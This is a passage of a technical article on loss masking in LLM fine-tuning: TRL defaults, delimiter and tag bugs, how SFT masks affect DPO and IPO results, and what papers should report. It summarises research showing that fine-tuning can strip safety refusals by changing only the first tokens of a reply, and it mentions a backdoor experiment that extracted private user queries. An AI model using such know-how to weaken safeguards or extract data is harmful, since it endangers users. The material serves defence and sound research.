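The weight is largest when the reference token is about 4.5 times as likely as the runner-up. This method had the best average on five of six models, but its lead over DFT was modest (31.77 against 29.30 on Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B), and it scored slightly below DFT on DeepSeekMath. Down-weighting only the easy tokens did worse than ordinary SFT, so on maths most of the benefit comes from reducing the weight of hard tokens. *InfoSFT* (2026) also favours tokens of medium probability, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than with uniform or DFT-style weights.

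### Protecting the first few tokens

A token's position can matter as much as its probability. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of the response. If a reply begins as a refusal, even a base model tends to continue refusing. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can therefore undo much of the safety training by changing only those first tokens.

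Their defence limits how far fine-tuning can move each position. If $\Delta_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$ between the model in training and the original safety-trained model, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\sigma(\beta_t\,\Delta_t)$$

The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by $2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\Delta_t)$. This factor is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as the token becomes likelier than it was in the original model, faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, its gradient is 70% of the ordinary one with $\beta_t = 0.1$ and less than a hundred-thousandth of it with $\beta_t = 2$.

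In their tests, models fine-tuned with this loss gave far fewer harmful answers than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and performed nearly as well on the new task. Performance drops little because most useful fine-tuning data doesn't require an unusual opening. Models would learn more slowly from data that does, such as answers that must begin with a code or a rare symbol.

Masking the first five tokens would be a weaker defence, because their probabilities could still drift, as those of masked prompts do. Qi and colleagues' loss has a milder form of this limitation, because it acts only on the prompts in the fine-tuning data. Scholz and colleagues likewise point out that limiting how far a model's outputs move on translation data does not constrain its answers to other prompts.

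Their experiments also show why developers have to measure safety directly after fine-tuning. In an 8-billion-parameter model, penalizing changes to important weights preserved most general abilities, but the model lost much of its ability to translate formally when asked. Of the methods tested at that size, only adding formality examples to the training data preserved this ability, and it didn't help when requests were worded differently. If refusals behave the same way, a few stock examples in the fine-tuning data won't be enough to protect them.

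## What do common training libraries do by default?

In TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, the default loss mask depends on the data format. TRL computes loss on the whole sequence if a conversation is stored as a list of messages, but only on the response if it is split into a prompt and a completion. Other libraries build on TRL and many scripts keep its defaults, so a developer can easily train on user text without deciding to.

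### One conversation, two formats

Suppose a user asks "What color is the sky?", the assistant answers "It is blue.", the user asks "And at night?" and the assistant answers "Black." In the messages format, all four messages go into one list, each labeled with its role. In the prompt-completion format, the first three go into the `prompt` field and the last goes into the `completion` field.

The table gives the labels implied by Hugging Face's 2026 manual for TRL 1.12.0. The third column is for messages with `assistant_only_loss` on. "Own tokens" means the text carries loss.

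| Text | Messages, default | Messages, assistant_only_loss | Prompt and completion, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the sky? | own tokens | −100 | −100 |
| It is blue. | own tokens | own tokens | −100 |
| And at night? | own tokens | −100 | −100 |
| Black. | own tokens | own tokens | own tokens |
| Tokens carrying loss | 16 | 6 | 2 |

The last row counts each word and punctuation mark as one token and leaves out the template.

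The two ways of masking user text treat earlier assistant replies differently. In *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a commenter recommends converting messages to the prompt-completion format, with code that puts everything except the last message into the prompt. This works well for the original poster's data, which has single questions and answers. In longer conversations, it also removes the loss from every assistant reply before the last.

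A completion is a list of messages, so it can include a tool call, the tool's output and a final answer. By default, all of it carries loss, including the tool's output. Also turning on `assistant_only_loss` should limit the loss to the assistant's part of the completion, since TRL can apply the completion mask and the assistant mask together.

Some settings appear to mask the prompt but don't. `completion_only_loss` needs a completion field, so it doesn't work with plain messages. Setting `dataset_text_field` to `"messages"` only names a column. A formatting function that joins a question and an answer into one string produces plain text, so the loss covers the whole sequence. If the developer tokenizes the data in advance without supplying labels or a mask, TRL copies the input into the labels, so the prompt carries loss too.

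The first example in the manual trains a small Qwen model with the default settings on Capybara, a set of multi-turn conversations in the messages format. Anyone who copies it also trains on the users' messages. This matters most if the messages are private, because loss on user queries makes them easier to extract from the trained model.

Masking also saves some memory in current versions of TRL. The default loss skips computing logits for tokens labeled −100, so if 200 of an example's 1,000 tokens carry loss, the trainer computes logits for only those 200.

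### Defaults in other software

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning libraries with thousands of users between them, had built directly on TRL's trainers. A changed default in TRL therefore reached their users at once. TRL had about 3 million downloads a month.

A library built on TRL can still have its own switch. Axolotl's is `train_on_inputs`, which a user sets to false in the forum thread *Training a Vision Language Model on Text Only Data* when configuring a model that answers tax questions. Setting it explicitly is safer than relying on the default, because the choice still applies if the default changes.

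The table compares the defaults of several versions and tools. PaliGemma is an image-and-text model from Google, and its processor is the code that prepares its inputs.

| Software and data | User text | Earlier assistant replies | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 1.12.0, messages | carries loss | carry loss | assistant_only_loss |
| TRL 1.12.0, prompt and completion | masked | masked, if in the prompt | completion_only_loss |
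| TRL 1.12.0, plain text | carries loss | carry loss | store a prompt and a completion |
| TRL 0.9.3, all formats | carries loss | carry loss | a special collator |
| TRL 0.20.0, example for image models | carries loss | carry loss | edit the collator |
| PaliGemma's processor, answer passed separately | masked | – | – |
| Tinker | developer decides | developer decides | a weight for each token |

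TRL's labels can only include a token in the loss or exclude it. Using a prompt loss weight between 0 and 1, which OpenAI's service once offered, requires a custom loss function in TRL. Tinker takes a separate weight for every token, so the developer's code has to specify how much each token counts toward the loss.

### From Alpaca to the current default

Stanford Alpaca, one of the first openly published instruction-tuned models, was trained in 2023 with its instructions masked from the loss. Some projects later copied its text layout, which puts one heading above the instruction and another above the response, but not the mask.

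Two developers could both follow Hugging Face's manual for TRL 0.9.3 with the same data and compute loss on different tokens. The manual gives a function for formatting examples "like Stanford-Alpaca did", which joins each question and answer into one string. By default, the trainer puts loss on the whole string. Another example on the same page uses nearly the same string but adds a collator that masks everything before the answer.

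In that version, putting the prompt and completion in separate fields did not mask the prompt, because the trainer joined them with the chat template and only the special collator applied masking. By version 0.19.1, according to Hugging Face, using separate fields was enough to get response-only loss. The same script and data, with no masking options set, could therefore train on prompts under the old version and mask them under the newer one.

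The old collator, DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM, has been removed from the library, but it is unclear which version was the last to include it. Hugging Face's *test sft trainer*, a copy of the library's tests from June 2025, still imports it, but it was gone by May 2026. Hugging Face's *Releases*, which covers versions 0.23 to 0.26, doesn't mention it by name. The notes for 0.25.0 include an entry that reads only "Remove deprecated", which could refer to the collator, but it may have been removed earlier.

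TRL has removed the old collator, but a textbook from June 2026 still teaches it, and an AI model recommended it to the user in the forum thread on masking questions. EasyDeL, a separate training library, has its own collator with the same name, so an import that fails in TRL may work there.

### Searching for a delimiter

The old collator looked for a string that marks the start of the response, such as "### Assistant:", and masked everything before it. For longer conversations, it also needed the string that starts each user message so it could mask those messages too. It did not work with packing.

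The search compares token IDs, and the same string can have different IDs depending on what comes before it. Hugging Face's old manual gives an example with Llama 2's tokenizer:

| Position of "### Assistant:" | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| On its own | 835, 4007, 22137, 29901 |
| After two line breaks | 2277, 29937, 4007, 22137, 29901 |

The delimiter's three hash signs become one token when it is tokenized alone but two tokens in a conversation, so the search finds no match. In the manual's example, this stops the run with an error. A collator that instead masked the whole conversation would drop it from training without stopping the run. The manual's fix is to tokenize the delimiter with a line break in front, remove the extra tokens at the start, and search for the remaining IDs.

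A partial match could be harder to notice, because the run would continue and the loss would look normal. In the same error message, the hash signs at the beginning of the conversation are encoded as a single token. A search for "### Human:" could therefore find the first user message and miss all the later ones, leaving them in the loss.

Text delimiters can also appear in the conversation itself. If a user pastes a document containing "### Assistant:", the search may treat part of the document as the response.

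### Tags in the chat template

The assistant_only_loss option requires a chat template with generation and endgeneration tags around the assistant's text. As the software fills in the template, it marks the tokens between the tags as the assistant's, so it finds every reply in a long conversation without searching for a string.

Many chat templates lack the tags that mark assistant tokens. In TRL 0.19.1 and 0.20.0, developers had to find or write a template that included them. TRL 1.12.0 adds the tags automatically for some model families, such as Qwen3, but developers still have to check the templates for other models. TRL can stop the run if an example has no assistant tokens, so missing tags tend to produce an error.

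Misplaced tags are a bigger risk because the mask still contains some assistant tokens, so the error is easy to miss. If the closing tag comes before the end-of-turn marker, the marker carries no loss and the model may not learn to stop. If the opening tag comes after an empty reasoning block, the model isn't trained to produce that block. Developers who add the tags by hand can catch both errors by checking both ends of the reply.

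### A boundary in the data

Developers can mark the boundary directly by putting the prompt and completion in separate fields. This is the simplest method for single exchanges, and it doesn't require tags in the template. But the trainer still has to find which token the boundary falls on.

TRL joins the prompt and completion before tokenizing them, so a single token can contain text from both. In the manual's example, the prompt is "The sky is" and the completion is " blue.", with a leading space. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the first completion token is " blue". If the developer puts the space at the end of the prompt instead, the prompt on its own has four tokens (three words and a space), but the joined text has only three tokens before " blue". Code that masks the first four tokens would mask " blue" and leave loss only on the full stop.

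The template can also change where the prompt ends and the response begins. The release notes for version 0.24.0 list a fix for prompt-completion labels that involves add_generation_prompt, the option that adds an assistant header to the end of a prompt. The notes include no description of the fault, but it may have affected whether the header counted as prompt or response. Version 0.25.0 then restricted the option to conversational data. Runs on different versions may therefore have different masks.

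### Truncated responses

TRL truncates examples to 1,024 tokens by default. If the prompt fills that limit, truncation removes the whole response, and with response-only loss the example contributes nothing to training. In a dataset of questions about documents, the model therefore trains only on examples with shorter documents.

The training log may not show this. Its token count includes every token the model processes, masked or not, and its average loss covers only the unmasked tokens from the other examples. If a whole batch has no response tokens, its mean loss is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the trainer filters undefined values out of the log by default. Counting the unmasked tokens in each example before training would catch the problem.

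With whole-sequence loss, examples whose prompts exceed the length limit still train the model, but only on prompt tokens. If there are many such examples, the model mostly learns to write documents, even though the developer expects it to learn to answer.

### Models that also accept images

Support for masking came later for image-and-text models. Hugging Face's manual for TRL 0.20.0 told developers to write their own collator. Its example copies the input into the labels and masks only the padding, so the user's questions carry loss, as do any placeholder tokens that stand for the image. The manual then checks the collator by printing the names of the fields in a batch, which confirms that labels exist but not which tokens they mask.

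Google's notebook for fine-tuning its medical model MedGemma also puts loss on both prompts and answers. A respondent in the forum thread *MedGemma finetuning* calls this the trainer's default behaviour and a standard approach for language modelling. The respondent adds that TRL has directly supported image models, including training them on completions only, since version 0.22.0.

Two models used for the same task may need different code to mask the question. In *Masking the user prompt/question for LLaVA loss computation*, a user found that PaliGemma's processor masks the question if it receives the answer separately. For LLaVA, another image model, the user joined the question and answer with a chat template and asked how to mask the question.

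In May 2026, `assistant_only_loss` still didn't work for models that can process images. In *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user got an error when trying to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B-Base on text alone, because the model also accepts images. Passing the text tokenizer directly to the trainer fixed the error, and the user later reported that the option worked well.

But the script in that thread also passed in a general-purpose collator, which builds labels without regard to who wrote each message. It can overwrite a correct mask, so the mask may still be wrong even though the error is gone. The original error was useful because it stopped the run before the model could train on the wrong tokens.

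The thread recommends the prompt-completion format as more reliable for text-only training, but that format has had problems too. Version 0.26.0 fixed a bug that occurred when image models were trained on text-only data in this format.

### Checking one batch

All these faults affect the labels, so the best test is to look at the labels the trainer will actually use. The following code takes one batch from a TRL trainer and prints only the text that carries loss:

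```python
batch = next(iter(trainer.get_train_dataloader()))

for row in batch["labels"]:
    kept = row[row != -100]
    print(len(kept), "tokens carry loss")
    print(tokenizer.decode(kept, skip_special_tokens=False))
```

With response-only loss on every reply, the printed text for the conversation about the sky should be "It is blue." and "Black.", each followed by an end-of-turn marker. With loss on the last reply only, it should be just "Black." and its marker, perhaps with the assistant header. If either question is in the printed text, the user's text carries loss.

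When checking which tokens carry loss, the beginning and end of each reply matter most. If the first word is missing, the boundary is probably off by a token. If the end marker is missing, the cause is probably a misplaced tag or a padding error. In agent sessions, tool outputs shouldn't carry loss unless the developer means to train on them. A count of zero loss-carrying tokens usually means that truncation has removed the response or that the mask is empty.

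Decoding joins the unmasked tokens into one text, which can hide where the gaps were. If the result looks odd, printing each token next to its label shows where the mask starts and stops. It is easiest to do this first without packing, then again with the settings for the real run.

One random batch may contain only short, simple examples, so the developer should also check the longest example, an example with several replies, and an example with a tool call, if the data has them. In software that uses separate weights, such as Tinker, the developer can do the equivalent check by decoding the target tokens whose weight isn't zero. The check is worth repeating after every library upgrade. Hugging Face's *Examples*, a page from the TRL 1.12.0 manual, already carried a notice that version 1.13.0 was out.

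## Can published alignment results be trusted when the mask is not reported?

An unreported mask matters little when all the methods being compared start from the same fine-tuned model and run in the same code, because they all use the same mask. It matters more when a reader compares scores from different papers. The choice of SFT loss can shift a model's average benchmark score by a few percent even after preference training, and many new preference methods improve on DPO by no more than that.

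### How much of the SFT loss survives DPO?

Chatterjee and colleagues ran DPO on all 525 of their fine-tuned models. Each pair of base model and SFT dataset has 35 starting points that differ only in the weights on prompt and response tokens. Every run used the same DPO stage, with two epochs on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback.

The table gives the average score on their five benchmarks after DPO. The first score in each pair is for the model that started from response-only SFT, and the second is for the best of the 35.

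| Model | Tülu-v2 | Alpaca-Cleaned | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2 → 32.2 | 28.8 → 32.4 | 24.8 → 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.1 → 50.7 | 49.4 → 51.5 | 38.2 → 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.4 → 46.1 | 43.1 → 43.1 | 41.5 → 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0 → 61.7 | 57.8 → 64.0 | 46.6 → 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.9 → 58.0 | 53.9 → 57.9 | 28.9 → 37.4 |

The relative gains range from 0% to 29% and average 8.01%. The median is 4.4%, or about two points. The two largest gains are for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on LIMA, and in both cases DPO had lowered the response-only model's score. Llama-3-8B fell from 45.5 to 28.9 after DPO, and even the best of its 35 versions reached only 37.4. A DPO recipe that lowers a model's score by 16 points is a poor setting for judging SFT losses. Without those two cases, the average gain is 4.9%.

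These gains have the same selection problem as the earlier SFT results, but Chatterjee and colleagues also give a fairer figure. They took the weights that had scored best before DPO and measured the same models afterwards, which gave an average gain of 2.44%. This figure can still reflect some luck, because DPO starts from the checkpoint that did well, and a model whose SFT run turned out well by chance may keep part of that advantage.

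DPO can also remove most of a difference. On Tülu-v2, the best version of Llama-3-8B led the response-only version by 8.6 points before DPO and 1.1 points after.

Readers of a paper with no stated mask usually want to know only whether the developers used response-only or whole-sequence loss. The existing runs could be used to answer this without new training. If the optimiser was AdamW, the five settings that mask the prompt are close to five repeats of response-only SFT, and the five with equal weights are close to five repeats of whole-sequence SFT. Comparing the two averages would show the effect of the mask without selecting among settings, and the spread within each group would show how much scores vary by chance.

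### Compared with the gains between preference methods

The frequency-masking paper by Saini and colleagues includes a recent table of preference methods to compare with these figures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with seven methods, including TDPO, which adds token-level control over how far the model departs from its reference, and TGDPO, which adds token-level reward guidance. The third column below averages the AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores, with MT-Bench multiplied by ten, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' average.

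| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Average of three tests | Relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 47.80 | 60.3 | −2.8% |
| DPO | 49.72 | 62.0 | – |
| SePO | 50.60 | 62.3 | +0.4% |
| TDPO | 49.90 | 62.6 | +0.8% |
| SparsePO | 51.10 | 62.8 | +1.2% |
| TGDPO | 51.40 | 62.8 | +1.2% |
| Frequency mask | 52.78 | 63.8 | +2.9% |

The four established methods that beat DPO beat it by about 1% or less, and the paper's own method beats it by 2.9%. Changing the SFT weights gave a gain of 2.44% with the fairer selection. These gains are only roughly comparable, because the benchmarks and models differ and a relative gain looks larger when the starting score is low. On MT-Bench, every method except SimPO scored between 8.40 and 8.53, and Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a commentary on Zephyr and other early DPO models, notes that people often attribute small MT-Bench differences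 to noise.

All seven methods started from the same Qwen model, so an unreported SFT mask can't explain their ranking. It would be a problem, though, to compare the 52.78 in this table with a score from another paper whose developers did their own SFT, possibly with a different mask.

Even when methods are compared from the same starting model, the best method for that model may not be the best for another. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, the length penalty improved DPO's AlpacaEval score on only one of the two Llama 3 models. Those models differ in far more than their loss masks, so this result doesn't show that a mask alone could reverse a ranking. Training Chatterjee and colleagues' 35 versions of one model with a second preference method would test directly whether it could.

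The mask matters much more for some claims than for benchmark averages. In the backdoor experiment on private queries, for example, masking the queries stopped most of the leak. If a paper measures how much user text a model leaks but doesn't report whether that text carried loss, it omits what may be the most important variable.

### The IPO loss before and after a code change

A paper can name its loss, print a formula and still leave readers unsure what the code calculated. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which researchers at DeepMind proposed as an alternative to DPO, is a well-documented case. In the notation used for DPO, its loss is

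$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO keeps pushing the two log-ratios apart, but more and more weakly. IPO aims for a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and pulls the model back if it overshoots, which is meant to limit overfitting.

The formula above sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) also prints it as a sum. The IPO paper tested the method only on bandits, which are simple choice problems with no text, and didn't discuss averaging the log-probabilities instead, according to Grinsztajn and colleagues, who include its first author.

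Hugging Face added IPO to TRL in version 0.7.5 (*IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*). The release notes for version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, report that a fix to the IPO loss led to "consistent results", but they give no scores. Grinsztajn and colleagues link the averaging in TRL's IPO code to a numbered code change whose number is among those in the 0.7.11 release. So TRL presumably summed the log-ratios over each response's tokens in versions 0.7.5 to 0.7.10 and averaged them from 0.7.11 on.

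Averaging the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them makes a large difference because IPO's target gap stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5. In the summed version, the chosen response's total log-ratio should exceed the rejected one's by 5. The averaged version applies the same target per token, so two responses of 200 tokens each would need a total gap of 1,000. A model is unlikely to get near that in an ordinary run, so the penalty for exceeding the target, which distinguishes IPO from DPO, would hardly ever apply.

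A developer who averages over tokens instead of summing can compensate by raising $\beta$. In the summarisation experiment by Grinsztajn and colleagues, the best $\beta$ for IPO was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages. These values set a target gap of 50 in total and 1.67 per token, respectively. At roughly 35 tokens per summary, 1.67 per token is about 58 in total, so the two tuned versions had nearly the same target.

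Hugging Face's own comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO could not have compensated in this way if the responses were long. Its recipe, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, lists ten values of $\beta$, which are 0.01 and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For pairs of 200-token responses, these values give total target gaps of 0.6 to 50 with sums, and 111 to 10,000 with averages. The ranges don't overlap, so no value in the summed scan gives the same total gap as any value in the averaged one.

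The recipe selects the method with `ipo` but gives no TRL version, so the same script would run a different loss depending on which release was installed. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) warned of a discrepancy in TRL's implementation. It also reported that, in the comparison, IPO did well on MT-Bench with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes. Argilla didn't link those scores to a version of the code, so they are weak evidence for or against IPO and can't show how much the fix changed its standing.

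In the manual for version 0.9.4, Hugging Face said the averaging followed the IPO paper, which conflicts with the account by Grinsztajn and colleagues. By version 1.10.0, Hugging Face had removed the remark about averaging from the IPO entry and offered length-normalised DPO as a separate option. In version 0.9.4, the standard DPO option used a sum and the IPO option used an average, so any comparison between them reflected that difference as well as the difference in loss. A fairer test would compare averaged IPO with length-normalised DPO.

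Reinforcement learning research has an older and better measured example. In 2020, *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* compared PPO with TRPO, an earlier algorithm. PPO earned higher rewards, mostly because of details that were found only in the code or described as minor additions to the algorithm.

### What the Zephyr checkpoint passes on

Many preference-tuning projects skip SFT and start from someone else's published checkpoint, so they inherit whatever mask its developers used. For example, Hugging Face's IPO comparison started half its runs from zephyr-beta-sft, the SFT model behind Zephyr-7B.

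*Zephyr*'s SFT model was probably trained with loss on the whole sequence. The paper reports the learning rate, a batch size of 512 and packing into sequences of 2,048 tokens, but its description of SFT doesn't mention a mask. The packing suggests there was none, because the collator that early versions of TRL needed for masking didn't work with packing. If Hugging Face used its own trainer in the standard way, the users' messages carried loss. A custom mask could have changed this, so inspecting the labels from the original training code would be more reliable.

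It is even less clear whether the end markers carried loss. PereLluis13's example of masked end markers came from a recipe in Hugging Face's alignment handbook, the code collection that accompanies Zephyr. If that recipe produced this checkpoint, training applied loss to user text, which the model would never have to write, but not to the end marker it needed to stop.

Preference methods use the SFT checkpoint differently. DPO usually uses it as both the starting point and the reference model. SimPO uses it only as the starting point, and ORPO doesn't need it if it starts from a base model. A paper that compares ORPO from a base model with DPO from the Zephyr checkpoint may also be comparing two SFT masks, even if the preference data is the same.

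A difference between DPO and IPO can't come from the mask when both start from zephyr-beta-sft and use the same data. The Zephyr and OpenHermes runs in Hugging Face's comparison differed in both starting model and preference data, so either or both could explain why IPO's results changed between them.

### What do papers leave out?

The table lists problems in eight works from 2024 to 2026. The sample is small and not random. Most of the works study loss functions, so they probably describe the loss more carefully than the average fine-tuning paper.

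| Work | What it specifies | Problem for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Prompt and response weights, and the divisor | No stated treatment of end markers, and no library version |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | Averaging in the preference loss | Two different descriptions of averaging in SFT |
| Bielik 11B v2 report | Mask on user instructions and control tokens | Control tokens may or may not include the end-of-turn marker |
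| Szep and colleagues | The personal data being tested for | No statement of whether input tokens carried loss |
| Study of terminal agents | Mask on "observation commands" | The term could mean the agent's commands or their output |
| Lambert's textbook | Formula and code for a token-level reward model | The formula weights responses equally, and the code weights tokens equally |
| Study of down-sampled DPO | A baseline called "length-normed DPO" | The baseline subtracts a length penalty and doesn't divide by length |
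| Meng and colleagues | Formula for KTO | A sign error would make bad responses likelier |

Only Szep and colleagues do not report the input mask at all. The other problems are mostly ambiguities and contradictions, which checking only whether a paper mentions its mask would miss.

Grinsztajn and colleagues describe one way of averaging the SFT loss in their text and another in their formula. They write that SFT batches are typically averaged over tokens (a token mean), but their formula divides each response's loss by its own length, which gives an example mean when averaged over a batch. The difference may have been small in their experiments because their SFT data consists of short summaries, but the two methods could produce quite different models on data with more varied lengths.

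Some developers, such as NVIDIA and the *Tulu 3* and Mellum2 teams, describe their masks or averaging more clearly, and published code supplies many of the missing details. Chatterjee and colleagues released their code, so a reader can check how it handles end markers. The reader also needs to know which library versions the code ran with, because the same script can compute a different loss after an upgrade, as with IPO. The gradient-accumulation error also depended on the library version, and a reader could not have found it from a formula or a training script.

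When a paper doesn't report its mask or release its code, a reader can still judge which conclusions are at risk. The mask is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference between two methods that share a checkpoint and a trainer, but it could easily explain a two-point lead over a number copied from another paper. The only good way to resolve the second case is to rerun the baseline in the same software.

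### The details to report

A short paragraph or appendix can hold everything a reader needs to reconstruct the loss:

- which messages carried loss in SFT, and whether that included reasoning, tool outputs, role headers and end markers
- what the trainer divided the summed loss by, and whether it counted tokens over the whole batch or within each mini-batch
- the length limit, whether the trainer packed examples, and how many responses lost their ends
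- the exact starting checkpoint, and the mask used to train it if anyone knows
- for preference tuning, whether the loss sums or averages log-ratios, the value of $\beta$, and the mask and divisor of any added SFT loss
- for a reward model, the token at which it reads the score
- the versions of the training libraries, and the number of runs behind each score

Here is how this might look for an imaginary model:

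> We computed the SFT loss on every assistant message and its end-of-turn marker, and masked all other tokens. We divided the summed loss by the number of unmasked tokens in the full batch. We did not pack examples, and dropped the 1.2% that exceeded 4,096 tokens. We started DPO from the SFT model and used summed log-ratios with β = 0.1 and no SFT loss. We used TRL 1.12.0 and report the mean of three runs.

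Developers should also publish one formatted training example with the label for each token. It should be a difficult example, such as a conversation with several replies and a tool call. Such an example would have shown readers of the terminal-agent study whether the masked "observation commands" were text the agent generated or output from the terminal.
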